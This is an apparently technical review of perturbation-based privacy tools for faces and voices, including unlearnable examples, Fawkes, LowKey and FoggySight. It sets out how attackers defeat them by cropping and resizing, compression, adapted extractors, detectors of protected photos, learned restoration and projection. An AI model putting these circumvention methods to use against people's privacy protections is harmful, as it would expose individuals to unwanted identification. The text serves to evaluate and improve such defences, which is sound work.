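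### What cropping and resizing do

Someone who scrapes photos to train a face recogniser usually first runs software that finds each face, crops it out and resizes it to the fixed size the network expects, often 112 × 112 pixels. In *Unlearnable Faces*, Oh, Park and Lee (2026) included this step in their tests. They pasted faces 50 to 200 pixels wide onto 224 × 224-pixel background scenes, protected the resulting photos, and let the attacker crop and resize the faces before training a network from scratch.

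The older methods worked when the photos were not cropped and resized. On full-size face photos of 50 people, error-minimising noise cut the attacker's accuracy on clean faces from 70.0% to 7.4%, where chance is 2%. The table shows the results with cropping and resizing for 25 people, where chance is 4%. The last column adds JPEG compression, which many platforms apply to uploaded photos.

| Protection | Crop, resize to 224 | Crop, resize to 112 | JPEG, crop, resize to 112 |
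|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 72.8 | 72.1 |
| Error-minimising, whole photo | 70.1 | 70.1 | 70.3 |
| Error-minimising, face only | 24.4 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| Robust error-minimising, whole photo | 74.8 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| Robust error-minimising, face only | 36.9 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Segue, true labels unavailable | 72.1 | 72.1 | 71.5 |
| LPID, the new method | 4.9 | 6.8 | 20.8 |

When the perturbation was spread over the whole photo, the attacker did almost as well as with no protection. One cause is that the attacker crops the photo to the face. A face 50 pixels wide covers only 5% of the photo, so cropping discards most of the perturbation.

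Oh and colleagues say that the older methods spread their perturbation budget over the whole image. This can't be quite right as an explanation, because the limit of 8/255 applies to each pixel separately, so changing the background doesn't reduce how much the face may change. More likely, the surrogate can already identify the person from the pattern in the background. Its error is then low, which leaves the optimiser little signal for making the face pixels predict the person on their own.

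The other cause is resizing, which removes fine patterns. Suppose the perturbation changes neighbouring pixels in a row by +8, −8, +8, −8 and so on. Halving the resolution averages each pair of neighbours, so the changes cancel out. If eight pixels change by +8 and the next eight by −8, halving the resolution leaves four pixels changed by +8 and four by −8, so the pattern survives. Enlarging a small face does less damage, but it still softens the fine pattern by filling in values between +8 and −8.

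The results for perturbations confined to the face fit this explanation. Resizing to 224 pixels enlarges every face, while resizing to 112 shrinks the faces that were 150 or 200 pixels wide. The attacker's accuracy was higher at 112 pixels than at 224 for both kinds of noise. For the robust variant, it rose from 36.9% to 74.0%.

Oh and colleagues also tested two other older methods. Those failed even on full-size faces, so cropping and resizing can't be the reason.

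### Optimising through the crop and resize

The new method, LPID, builds the attacker's processing into the error-minimising objective:

min over *θ* of Σᵢ [ min over *δᵢ* of *L*( *f*( *T*(*xᵢ* + *mᵢ*·*δᵢ*); *θ* ), *yᵢ* ) ], with every |*δᵢ*| ≤ 8/255

The mask *mᵢ* is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere, and *T* crops the face and resizes it to 224 pixels. Each pixel that *T* produces is a weighted average of pixels in the published photo, so the owner can calculate how a change to the photo would affect the surrogate's error. Details that *T* removes do not affect that error, so the optimiser concentrates on patterns that survive. In LPID's perturbations, 93% of the energy was in the low frequencies that Oh and colleagues expect resizing to preserve, compared with 33% when they optimised without *T*.

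The owner doesn't need to know the attacker's exact settings. Perturbations computed for 224 pixels also worked at 112 pixels, where they reduced the attacker's accuracy to 6.8%, close to the chance level of 4%. They also worked with a different resizing formula (6.3%) and with added blur (6.9%).

An ablation with 50 people tested each part of the method. Without protection, the attacker's accuracy was 71.1%. Ordinary noise over the whole photo lowered it only to 70.3%, confining the noise to the face with a mask lowered it to 25.4%, and also optimising through *T* lowered it to 2.3%, about chance level. Once the owner optimises through *T*, the mask makes no difference, because the crop inside *T* already keeps the background from influencing the result.

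Oh and colleagues conclude that optimising through *T* is the decisive step, and only the version that does so reached chance level. But *T* includes both the crop and the resize. Confining the noise to the face, which addresses only the crop, accounted for 45 of the 68 percentage points gained. So the crop was the bigger problem in this ablation, and resizing explains most of the rest.

The result also holds without the artificial scenes. When the attacker only shrank ordinary face photos from 224 to 112 pixels, accuracy was 6.3% with LPID and 35.7% with error-minimising noise. Four different attacking networks reached between 4.4% and 9.1% accuracy against LPID, although all four were convolutional. LPID's perturbations were about as visible as the original error-minimising noise by one standard measure of image quality, and somewhat more visible by another.

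JPEG compression remains a weakness. At quality 85, the attacker's accuracy rose to 20.8%, five times chance. Oh and colleagues say social platforms usually compress photos to a quality of about 70 to 85, so many real uploads would lose more detail than the photos in this test.

The tests also leave out some conditions an attacker would meet in practice. Recognisers often rotate a face to level the eyes before cropping, but *T* doesn't include this rotation. Everyone in the attacker's collection was protected, whereas in Huang and colleagues' experiment the network could learn about faces from more than 10,000 unprotected people.

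Segue may have done poorly in the table because these people were new to the generator, or because the attacker cropped and resized their faces. Oh and colleagues had labelled each photo for the generator with the most similar person in its training data. If two photos of Ana resemble different people, they may get different patterns, and neither will reliably predict Ana. With true labels, Segue held the attacker to 3.4% accuracy on full-size faces and 21.2% on faces shrunk to 112 pixels. Labels matter a great deal, but resizing weakens Segue even with true labels.

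### Compression, greyscale and filtering

Researchers knew before 2026 that simple processing weakens these perturbations. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023) tested 12 protection methods against simple compression, such as saving pictures as JPEGs or converting them to greyscale. Compression restored average accuracy to 81.73% on CIFAR-10, the set of small object pictures. Greyscale works by removing patterns that depend on colour.

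The attacker can try several kinds of processing and keep whichever works best, but the owner has to choose one perturbation beforehand. To prepare for such processing, Segue trains its generator with blurring, sharpening, flipping and adversarial changes to the photos. Its protection held up at every JPEG quality tested, from 80 down to 20. But the training did not include resizing to a different resolution, which may be why accuracy rose to 21.2% in the later test.

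*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removes a random band of frequencies from the pictures at every step of training its generator, so that the pattern has to work using only the remaining frequencies. When an attacker filtered out fine detail before training, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 13.54% to 54.16% with one older method, but only from 9.41% to 10.13% with FUSE, where chance is 10%.

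JPEG compression was harder to withstand. Cai and colleagues describe accuracy as close to random guessing over a wide range of JPEG qualities, but when they combined compression with their filter, accuracy reached 25.41% at quality 50 and 54.56% at quality 10. Quality 10 is severe compression, though a network trained on clean pictures still reached 82.24% at that setting. They did not test FUSE on faces, and Oh and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so it isn't clear whether spreading a pattern over all frequencies would help once an attacker crops the photo.

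### Voices

There is little evidence on voices. *HiddenSpeaker* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) appears to contain the only published experiment that perturbs training speech to prevent speaker verification and reports equal error rates on clean speech. Speaker verification means deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, so guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%.

Zhang and Huang used a simplified error-minimising method that keeps the surrogate fixed and adjusts only the noise. They protected all the training recordings in two collections, one with 1,211 speakers and one with 2,000, and trained four networks on each. The test recordings came from the standard VoxCeleb1-O set, whose speakers do not appear in the training data. The table gives equal error rates in percent.

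| Network | 1,211 speakers, clean | 1,211 speakers, protected | 2,000 speakers, clean | 2,000 speakers, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 4.8 | 24.9 | 3.7 | 23.6 |
| DS-TDNN | 5.3 | 22.4 | 3.8 | 21.3 |
| MFA-Conformer | 5.3 | 25.1 | 4.1 | 26.0 |
| MFA-TDNN | 4.9 | 28.5 | 3.8 | 26.6 |

Random noise raised the error rate by at most about one percentage point, so the optimised pattern matters. The optimised noise also worked on networks other than the surrogate. When Zhang and Huang computed it with MFA-TDNN, the other three networks had error rates of 23.5% to 26.4%. A pattern computed from only one recording per speaker, then used on all of that speaker's recordings, still gave error rates of roughly 20% to 25%.

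An error rate of 24.9% means that three in four decisions are still right, so Zhang and Huang go too far in concluding that a network with such error rates can't verify speakers correctly. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that error rate corresponds to about 0.83 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Huang and colleagues reduced face verification to 0.53 on the same scale by protecting an entire dataset.

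An attacker with several recordings of the same unknown speaker could reduce the error rate further by averaging the comparison scores. With five comparisons, it would fall from 24.9% to about 6.5% if the comparisons were independent, and by less in practice.

Zhang and Huang perturbed a fixed segment of each recording and trained the networks on only that segment, so the experiment also did not test the audio equivalent of cropping. Developers often train on randomly positioned segments and add noise or echo, which could misalign or mask the perturbation. In the EEG experiments, random time shifts alone raised identification well above chance. Zhang and Huang acknowledge the fixed segment as a limitation and leave random segments, noise and echo to future work.

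The test speakers were not in the training data, so the experiment measures whether protecting a whole collection stops a network from learning to compare voices. It doesn't show how much one person would gain by protecting only their own recordings. The face results suggest the gain would be small, since a network trained mostly on other people's clean photos could still verify the 50 protected people well.

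Other recent audio work has different aims. *PosCUDA* (2024) makes recordings of spoken commands and digits unlearnable, so its results are about recognising words, not speakers. *SafeSpeech* (2025) protects recordings against programs that imitate a voice. A perturbation could stop such a program from copying Ana's voice convincingly without stopping a recogniser from identifying her, or the reverse.

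### Attackers without a pretrained recogniser

The attackers in these experiments train their networks from scratch, and on small groups of people these networks don't recognise faces very well even without protection. In the tests by Oh and colleagues, the attacker identified only about 73% of clean photos correctly when choosing among 25 people. Because a network trained from scratch has to learn to tell faces apart using the protected photos, the shortcut in those photos can interfere with everything it learns.

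An attacker who starts with a pretrained network doesn't depend on the protected photos in this way. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) showed this on CIFAR-10 in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on pictures with error-minimising noise classified 18.47% of clean pictures correctly. A pretrained ResNet-18, further trained on the same pictures with the first two of its four blocks frozen, classified 64.93% correctly.

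## Tests against pretrained, adapted and later face recognisers

Large face recognition services usually identify people with a pretrained feature extractor, which learned to compare faces from other people's photos, rather than by training a classifier on the people they want to identify. Perturbing Ana's photos can't protect her from such a service by spoiling its training, so it helps only if it changes the features the extractor computes from them. Two free tools, Fawkes and LowKey, try to do this, and both worked in their developers' tests. In 2021 another group defeated both and argued that no tool of this kind can provide lasting protection.

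### Finding a face by its nearest neighbour

Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020), in *FoggySight*, describe how such a service works. A company scrapes photos that come with a name, such as social media portraits. Its extractor *F* turns each photo into a vector, and the company stores the vectors with the names in a collection called the gallery. When a customer submits a new photo *q*, the service looks for the stored photo *x* with the smallest distance:

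*D*(*q*, *x*) = ‖ *F*(*q*)/‖*F*(*q*)‖ − *F*(*x*)/‖*F*(*x*)‖ ‖²

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the distance runs from 0 for identical directions to 4 for opposite ones. The service returns the name on the nearest photo, or a list of the nearest 50 for a person to check. Adding someone new to the gallery takes one photo and no training.

Suppose a clean photo of Ana, taken by a shop camera, is at a distance of 0.6 from her stored photos and 1.1 from the nearest photo of Ben. The service returns "Ana". If a perturbation moves all her stored photos to a distance of 1.5 from the clean photo, the service returns "Ben". The gallery takes the place of the training data here because the user can perturb what goes into it, but not the photo that someone later submits.

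### Fawkes and LowKey

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, move each of the user's photos towards a photo of someone else. The tool compares the user with a random selection of other people and picks one whose features are very different. It then solves

min over *δ* of Dist( *F*(*x*ₜ), *F*(*x* + *δ*) ), with the visible change at most *ρ*

where *x* is the user's photo and *x*ₜ is a photo of the other person. A clean photo of the user then lands in a region where the attacker has stored nothing under the user's name, and a third person's photo is likely to be nearest. This works better when the attacker's model covers more people. In one test the protection rate was 68% with two people in the model and over 99% with more than six.

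The Fawkes team also tested three commercial services, using 82 photos of one team member. They uploaded 50 perturbed photos to each service and tried to identify the person in the 32 they had left clean. With ordinary perturbations, Microsoft Azure identified the person in none of the 32, Amazon Rekognition in about two thirds and Face++ in all of them. When the team computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained extractor, none of the services identified the person in any of the 32.

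*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) alters each photo so that its features move away from the original ones instead of towards another person's. It does this for four feature extractors at once, with and without blur, and calculates each step through the face detection and alignment that a recogniser performs first. The tests protected 100 of the 530 celebrities in the FaceScrub dataset, and the Rekognition test added a million photos of other people. The table shows how often, in percent, each service identified a protected person from a clean photo.

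| Service and search | Clean photos in gallery | Fawkes photos in gallery | LowKey photos in gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rekognition, nearest match | 93.7 | 77.5 | 0.6 |
| Rekognition, nearest 50 | 95.4 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| Azure, nearest match | 90.5 | 74.2 | 0.1 |

Fawkes did far worse in this test than in its developers' own. Cherepanova and colleagues were promoting a competing tool, but their test was much larger and used the Fawkes team's own code at its highest setting. The two groups may also have measured success differently. The Fawkes team counted a success whenever Rekognition reported no match, but Rekognition reports only matches above a similarity threshold. A person's stored photo can fall below that threshold and still be the nearest one in the gallery.

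LowKey was weaker on full-size photos. In a smaller test with ten people, Rekognition still placed the right person among the nearest 50 in 32.5% of attempts, compared with 98.5% without protection. With only five photos of each person in the gallery, the figure fell to 11%. Every stored photo gives the service another chance of a match, so a user who posts less is better protected.

These results describe the services as they were in 2020 and 2021.

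### One perturbation against every later model

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that such tests leave out the order of events. The user perturbs a photo once, before posting it. The attacker then scrapes and keeps the photo, and may not choose a model until years later.

The contest between user and attacker can be modelled as two games. In the static game, which has a single round, the user perturbs some photos and the attacker builds a recogniser from them. The user wins if the recogniser misidentifies a clean photo. All the tests of Fawkes and LowKey took this form.

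In the repeated game, the user posts more photos in every round and may switch to a better tool, while the attacker keeps all the earlier photos and may switch to a better model. Suppose that in round ten the attacker finds a model that resists the tools used up to round five. The attacker can then build the gallery from the first five rounds alone, so later improvements to the tool don't help the user. This works as long as the old photos still resemble the user, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that recognisers can match photos of a face taken ten years apart.

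The user can respond to the attacker only with new photos, which the attacker doesn't need, so this isn't the usual arms race in which each side answers the other's last move.

### Extractors adapted to the perturbation

To test whether attackers can do this, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the same 530 celebrities. They put 70% of each person's photos in the gallery and kept the rest as clean test photos. One person at a time perturbed all of their gallery photos, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 such people.

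The tools worked fairly well against WebFace, an ordinary extractor. The error rate was 55 to 77% for protected people, depending on the tool, and 8% for unprotected people. This test favoured the original Fawkes, which had used WebFace as its surrogate.

The researchers then took photos of other people, perturbed them with the public tools, and tuned the extractor to recognise each person in both the original and perturbed versions. The tuned extractor recognised protected people about as often as anyone else. It had not seen these people during tuning, so what it learned about the perturbations carried over to new faces. It also resisted the tools on a second dataset of 150 celebrities.

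This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the perturbations are already fixed, whereas ordinary adversarial training has to prepare a model for perturbations computed against it. Shan and colleagues had tested a version of the harder case, in which the attacker's extractor had undergone much more adversarial training than the user's, and the protection rate fell to 64%. A more visible perturbation restored it to 100%, but a user would have to know to apply one before posting.

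Adaptation also worked when the attacker trained an identity classifier. Before adaptation, Fawkes and LowKey caused errors at least 93% of the time for a linear classifier trained on fixed features, compared with 73 to 77% for nearest-neighbour matching. After adaptation, the error rates for both the classifier and nearest-neighbour matching were close to those for unprotected people. Good results against a trained classifier can therefore overstate protection against a gallery search that uses an unadapted model.

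Robust models are often slightly less accurate, so an attacker might hesitate to adapt a whole system just to identify the few people who use Fawkes. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy by running the most accurate model first and using the robust one only when the best match was poor. On ordinary photos, the combination was at least as accurate as the most accurate model alone.

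### Later models, or only different ones

An attacker might not need to know about the tools. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested seven extractors that nobody had adapted to the perturbations. The original Fawkes, version 0.3, substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace. Version 1.0 caused a 100% error rate on its new surrogate, Celeb1M, and also worked against several older extractors. It failed against MagFace and a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the researchers had tuned on faces. LowKey worked against MagFace and the other conventional extractors, but not CLIP.

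These results are presented as evidence that an attacker need only wait, but the release dates weaken that claim. Fawkes 1.0 came out in April 2021, after both of the models that defeated it, MagFace (March 2021) and CLIP (January 2021). LowKey appeared in the same month as CLIP. The tests show that the perturbations failed on models unlike their surrogates. An attacker who waits will find more such models, but so will one who tries everything already available.

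"Failed" also needs some qualification for LowKey, which roughly doubled the tuned CLIP model's error rate, from about 8% on unprotected photos to 16% on photos of LowKey users. But the model still recognised those users in 84% of photos, so LowKey gave them little protection.

A separate experiment with object recognition tested the effect of time. The researchers perturbed pictures to mislead four models available in 2015, then showed them to models from the following five years. A model from December 2015 classified 8% of the perturbed pictures correctly, and one from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, compared with 83% of clean pictures. Accuracy did not rise steadily, since one model from 2018 reached 49% and another from April 2020 reached only 38%.

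Higher accuracy on clean photos doesn't guarantee resistance to the perturbations either. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fully tuned CLIP on faces, its accuracy rose above 95%, but it lost most of its resistance. They recovered the resistance by averaging the tuned weights with the original ones, which lowered accuracy by a few points.

### One unprotected photo

In all these tests the user had perturbed every photo in the gallery. When Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also added a single clean one, the protection rate dropped sharply, because a nearest-neighbour search doesn't average over a person's photos. In the example with Ana, if 49 of her stored photos lie at a distance of 1.5 and one lies at 0.6, the nearest photo is still hers.

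Clean photos weaken protection somewhat less when the recogniser is a trained classifier, because it fits all the photos together. Even so, Shan and colleagues found that their protection rate fell below 39% once more than 15% of a user's training photos were clean.

Photos with outdated protection have the same effect as unprotected photos. When half of a user's photos carried Fawkes 0.3 and half carried Fawkes 1.0, the error rate on Celeb1M was 6%, compared with 100% for version 1.0 alone. The older perturbation never worked on Celeb1M, so half of the photos were effectively clean. By April 2021, people had downloaded Fawkes about 500,000 times, and switching to the new version could not protect the photos they had already posted.

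Most adults also have photos online from before the first of these tools appeared in 2020. An attacker can build a gallery from those photos alone, and then even a perfect perturbation of later photos gives no protection. For people with named photos from that period, this is the most damaging argument, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about future models. It doesn't apply to a child, or to someone who has never posted a named photo.

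### Detecting protected photos

An attacker who can recognise protected photos can discard them and keep any clean ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on the photos of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For both LowKey and the strongest setting of Fawkes, the detector flagged 99.8% of the protected photos (recall), and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were protected (precision). It still flagged 98.4% of the photos protected with the weakest Fawkes setting, which perturbs photos the least.

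A detector trained only on Fawkes photos was also 99.4% accurate on LowKey photos, but one trained on LowKey photos flagged only 43.9% of Fawkes photos. A new tool might therefore escape detection for a while.

The precision depends on the share of photos that are protected, which was half in this test. If only one in a thousand scraped photos were protected, the same detector would wrongly flag about two unprotected photos for every protected one. Those errors hardly matter to an attacker who is only cleaning up a gallery. They matter more if police use the detector to find people trying to hide, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fear, because most of the people it flagged would not have used a protection tool.

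### Attackers who hold clean and protected pairs

An attacker can also use a public protection tool to learn how to undo its perturbations. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *BridgePure*, consider an attacker who has a few hundred clean photos similar to the protected ones. The attacker runs them through the tool and uses the resulting pairs to train an image-generating model to turn protected photos back into clean ones. The attacker can then apply the model to protected photos it was not trained on.

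The test used photos of 100 people from a face dataset, with perturbations meant to spoil the training of a classifier. The table shows how accurately a classifier trained on the photos identified people in clean ones. When the training photos were not perturbed, it was right 87.8% of the time.

| Type of perturbation | Protected photos | General restoration | Restored using 500 pairs | Restored using 4,000 pairs |
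|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 1.7 | 86.5 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| Simple synthetic shortcut (LSP) | 2.3 | 78.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 3.2 | 79.6 | 82.5 | 87.5 |

With 500 pairs, protection disappeared for two of the three perturbations and nearly disappeared for the third. General restoration, which uses a model trained on other celebrities' photos and needs no pairs, still restored accuracy to between 78% and 87%. An attacker with no access to the tool could therefore have removed most of the protection.

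The experiment didn't include Fawkes or LowKey, and a method that restores photos for training might be less successful at moving stored vectors back to the right place. Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that a protection service should check whether people own the photos they upload. This would make it harder for an attacker to collect pairs from a particular user's photos, but it wouldn't prevent general restoration.

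### Re-tests from 2026

Researchers still use Fawkes and LowKey for comparison, but rarely against new recognisers. *AuraMask* (2026) compares both with a set of decorative photo filters, using ArcFace, VGGFace2 and FaceNet models, whose designs all date from 2018 or earlier. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) applies Fawkes at its middle setting and rebuilds faces from the vectors of the protected photos. Another recogniser still often matched the rebuilt faces to the right person, so the vectors had kept a good deal of identity information after Fawkes shifted them.

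The most thorough recent evaluation, *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), leaves out both tools but covers their successors. It examines thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026. Most studies of these methods had shrunk the whole photo, or a box around the face, to the size the recogniser accepts. Real systems also align the face before cropping it, by turning and scaling it to a standard position.

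The researchers compared a standard method of perturbing photos with their own method, which concentrates on the face. They also made versions of both perturbations that account for alignment. The table gives the percentage of protected photos that no longer matched their clean originals, at a threshold where 1% of pairs of different people match.

| Perturbation | Four older recognisers, whole photo | Four older recognisers, aligned face | Three newer recognisers, whole photo | Three newer recognisers, aligned face |
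|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8 | 24.4 | 40.9 | 1.9 |
| Standard, computed through alignment | 68.2 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Face-focused | 92.9 | 86.0 | 75.5 | 35.1 |
| Face-focused, computed through alignment | 95.9 | 98.2 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

For the standard method, nearly all of the apparent protection against newer recognisers came from testing on the wrong input. Most of the loss of protection came from resampling the face at a different scale or position, and little came from cropping away the background. Cropping removed more of the protection in Oh and colleagues' experiments on recognisers trained from scratch, where the faces filled only a small part of each photo. Here, the aligned crop covered about 61% of the photo.

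The problem also appeared in commercial services. On Face++, one perturbation succeeded 72.0% of the time in the whole-photo test but 13.1% of the time in practice.

The last row suggests that newer models don't automatically defeat old perturbations. The researchers computed these perturbations using recognisers from 2016 to 2019, but they hid 83.9% of photos from three more recent ones. In 2021, LowKey already accounted for face alignment when computing its perturbations, which may be one reason it held up better than Fawkes. However, nobody had adapted the newer recognisers to these perturbations, and the test doesn't cover models developed after the perturbations.

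No one appears to have repeated the 2021 experiment directly, with the original Fawkes and LowKey photos in the gallery and a current recogniser. A repeat would be easy to run, and five years of progress would make it a much better test than the original of whether someone can defeat the perturbations by waiting for a newer recogniser.

### Can any such protection last?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that no perturbation of this kind can protect users. Several steps of their argument don't depend on predictions about the future. Users can't change a photo that someone else has copied. Attackers can adapt to a public tool, and the adaptation works for people they have never seen. One clean photo is often enough to identify someone, and many people posted clean photos long ago.

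The remaining step is the prediction that, for any perturbation, even one not yet invented, someone will eventually build a model that resists it. Experiments on three versions of two tools can't prove this, but the attacker has to succeed only once. If each new model had an independent 10% chance of resisting a given perturbation, the chance that at least one of 20 models did would be 88%. Real models resemble each other, so their chances aren't independent and the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise with every new kind of model.

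There is also a more basic reason to expect the prediction to hold. These tools have to leave the photo recognisable to the user's friends, so they preserve the features people use to recognise a face. A perturbation could keep working only if software never learned to rely on the same features, and nothing about either tool gives reason to expect that.

Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful in their survey, arguing that small perturbations have misled every generation of models trained in the usual way, so the protective approach will carry over to new systems. This is compatible with the pessimistic argument. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues accept that someone could design a perturbation against CLIP too, but it would protect only photos that users have not yet posted.

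### Secret patterns and decoys

Adaptation works because everyone's perturbations come from the same public procedure. If the tool added secret randomness for each user, an extractor trained to resist Ben's perturbations might not resist Ana's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call this an open problem in a footnote and point out that it wouldn't stop an attacker who waits for a better model. An attacker could also defeat the secret randomness with a few pairs of original and perturbed images. On a set of small object pictures with a shortcut for each class, Wang, Lu and colleagues needed only five such pairs from a class to restore its accuracy completely. A user who posts a protected photo after a friend has posted the original gives the attacker one such pair.

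FoggySight deals with clean photos already in the gallery. Other users, called protectors, post photos of themselves, perturbed so that the extractor places them near Ana's average vector. When someone searches for Ana, these decoys crowd out her own photos, and the service returns the names of several protectors. Evtimov and colleagues tested this with 19 people. When the protectors knew the service's extractor, they needed two to four decoys for each clean photo. Against Azure, whose extractor they didn't know, they needed more decoys and stronger perturbations, but could reduce identification to below 10%.

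The scheme needs many cooperating people. If only one protector helped Ana, the service would confidently name that person instead, and a stalker or the police might act on the mistake. Decoys also work only if the attacker keeps adding new photos. An attacker who uses only photos from before 2020 never collects the decoys, and one with a better extractor will match each decoy to the protector it really shows.

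### Protection for a limited time

In the repeated game, a user loses if any later model identifies them, but some people need protection only for a while. Someone who attends a protest may care mostly about searches in the following weeks. An employer or a stalker may have access to only one ordinary service and be unable to adapt it. Against such an attacker, the protection LowKey gave against Rekognition in 2021 was useful, at least for people without clean photos in the gallery. Shan and colleagues wrote that they were under no illusion that Fawkes was future-proof.

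Whether a temporary benefit is worth having depends on what people would do without the tool. Someone who would have posted the photos anyway loses little by perturbing them, apart from some image quality and the risk that a detector singles them out. But if people post only because they trust the tool, they give an attacker photos the attacker would not otherwise have. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think such tools are harmful because of this second group, but they did not measure how large it is.

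## Probes for identity that the headline accuracy misses

Even when a classifier trained on protected data scores near chance on clean data, its inner layers may still distinguish between people. A different kind of classifier may also identify people from the same recordings, and a model trained for an unrelated task may reveal identity.

### Reusing the features of a failed classifier

A network will give wrong answers on clean data if its last layer has learned to rely on the added pattern, even when some of its features are useful. An attacker can discard that layer and train a new one.

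Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, tried this with networks trained on protected versions of CIFAR-10. They saved each network after every pass through the data, then fitted a new last layer to 5,000 clean labelled pictures, a tenth of the original training set, while keeping the other layers frozen. This changes only how much weight each existing feature receives. The same procedure on an untrained network reached 35.97% accuracy, so only accuracy clearly above that suggests a network learned something useful from the protected pictures.

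They also tested *orthogonal projection*, which needs no clean pictures. The attacker fits a linear classifier to the protected pictures, which gives one weight vector per class, and removes the part of every picture that lies along those vectors. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the weight vectors, each picture *x* becomes

*x* − *Q Q*ᵀ*x*

The attacker then trains a new network on the results. This works when the linear classifier's weights mostly reproduce the added pattern. In the example with Ana and Ben, the linear rule computes *s* + 100*p*, so the projection removes a direction that is almost entirely *p* and has almost the same effect as dropping *p*, which restored accuracy to 84%.

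The table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures in percent.

| Perturbation | Ordinary training | New last layer | Training after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 24.56 | 39.56 | 65.17 |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 14.49 | 34.09 | 89.98 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 7.96 | 69.99 | 14.74 |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 10.03 | 66.79 | 90.37 |
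| Autoregressive | 13.77 | 58.73 | 13.03 |

An owner who tried only one of these attacks could easily choose a perturbation that the other defeats. With one error-minimising pattern per class, the network's features were no better than random ones, but projection restored accuracy to about 90%. Error-maximising perturbations resisted projection, but the network's features still supported 70% accuracy. This makes sense because these perturbations contain real features of other classes, so a network that learns them also learns something about the objects. Adversarial training restored accuracy to 84–86% for all five perturbations.

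For the new last layer, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report the highest test accuracy among each network's saved versions, so a gain of three or four points over the untrained network means little. They also don't compare the results with a network trained only on the 5,000 clean pictures. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a network trained on 10,000 clean pictures alone reached 84%, so an attacker with 5,000 might do as well without the protected data. From the 70% we can conclude that the network learned something from the protected pictures, but not that an attacker would gain by using them.

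The network's design matters too. With one error-minimising pattern per class, training made the features of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, 12 percentage points worse, but made a vision transformer's features 7.5 points better. The transformer learned useful features from every type of protected data in the study. The main EEG experiments on clean data used only convolutional networks.

### Patterns that a linear classifier cannot find

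Projection depends on a linear classifier finding the pattern. Other researchers had observed that a linear classifier can predict the class almost perfectly from most perturbations alone, and suggested that this explains why they work. (This is a separate question from whether protected data make the network itself behave more linearly.)

Autoregressive perturbations are a counterexample. Each class has its own fixed rule, which generates the change to each pixel from the changes to nearby pixels. A linear classifier trained on these perturbations reached 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean pictures. Yet the perturbations reduced a deep network's accuracy on clean pictures to 13.77%. A small convolutional network can tell the classes' perturbations apart, so a pattern apparently needs to be easy for the attacker's network to learn, but need not be easy for a linear model.

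The EEG patterns of Chen and colleagues are more vulnerable to projection, since each person has one fixed pattern. However, projection removes one dimension per class, which can reduce accuracy when there are many people. On a 100-class image dataset, it cut the accuracy of a network trained on clean images from 74.14% to 26.78%, because the linear classifier's weights describe real features when the images are clean. When each class had its own random pattern, projection still raised accuracy from 1.30% to 51.23%.

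Subtracting each class's average picture left accuracy at about 13% for the two perturbations tested. The subtraction removes the added pattern, but it also subtracts the class's average clean picture, which then acts as a new fixed pattern. This should be less of a problem for EEG, because averaging many trials cancels most of the brain activity. Subtracting one trial from another avoids the problem.

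### Features learned early and then lost

A network may also learn useful features before it relies on the added pattern. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tracked a network training on protected CIFAR-10 pictures. For about three passes through the data, accuracy rose on both the protected training pictures and the clean test pictures. Then training accuracy jumped and clean accuracy fell. This complicates the simple shortcut account, in which the network relies on the easier pattern from the start.

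The early layers seem to determine which features the network learns. Dang and colleagues copied either the first two or the last two blocks of a network trained on clean pictures into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on protected pictures. The new network was more accurate on clean pictures when it had the first two blocks.

These observations led to an attack called progressive staged training, which needs no clean pictures. During training, the attacker checks whether pictures with the same label have unusually similar features, a sign that the network is learning the pattern. If they do, the attacker returns to the previous saved version of the network and slows learning in the early layers.

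Staged training raised average clean accuracy across six network designs from 21.5% to 63.4% with error-minimising perturbations and from 12.5% to 65.6% with error-maximising ones. Adding random colour changes and a final round of ordinary training raised the 63.4% to 88.5%, but colour changes alone can weaken a perturbation, so the 63.4% is better evidence that protecting the early layers helps. When the training pictures were clean, the method lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 78.6%.

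This doesn't contradict the finding that sample-wise error-minimising perturbations leave few useful features. Fitting a new last layer only tests what one training run retained, while staged training changes the run itself. The protected data may still contain something useful to learn, even if one network trained on them has poor features.

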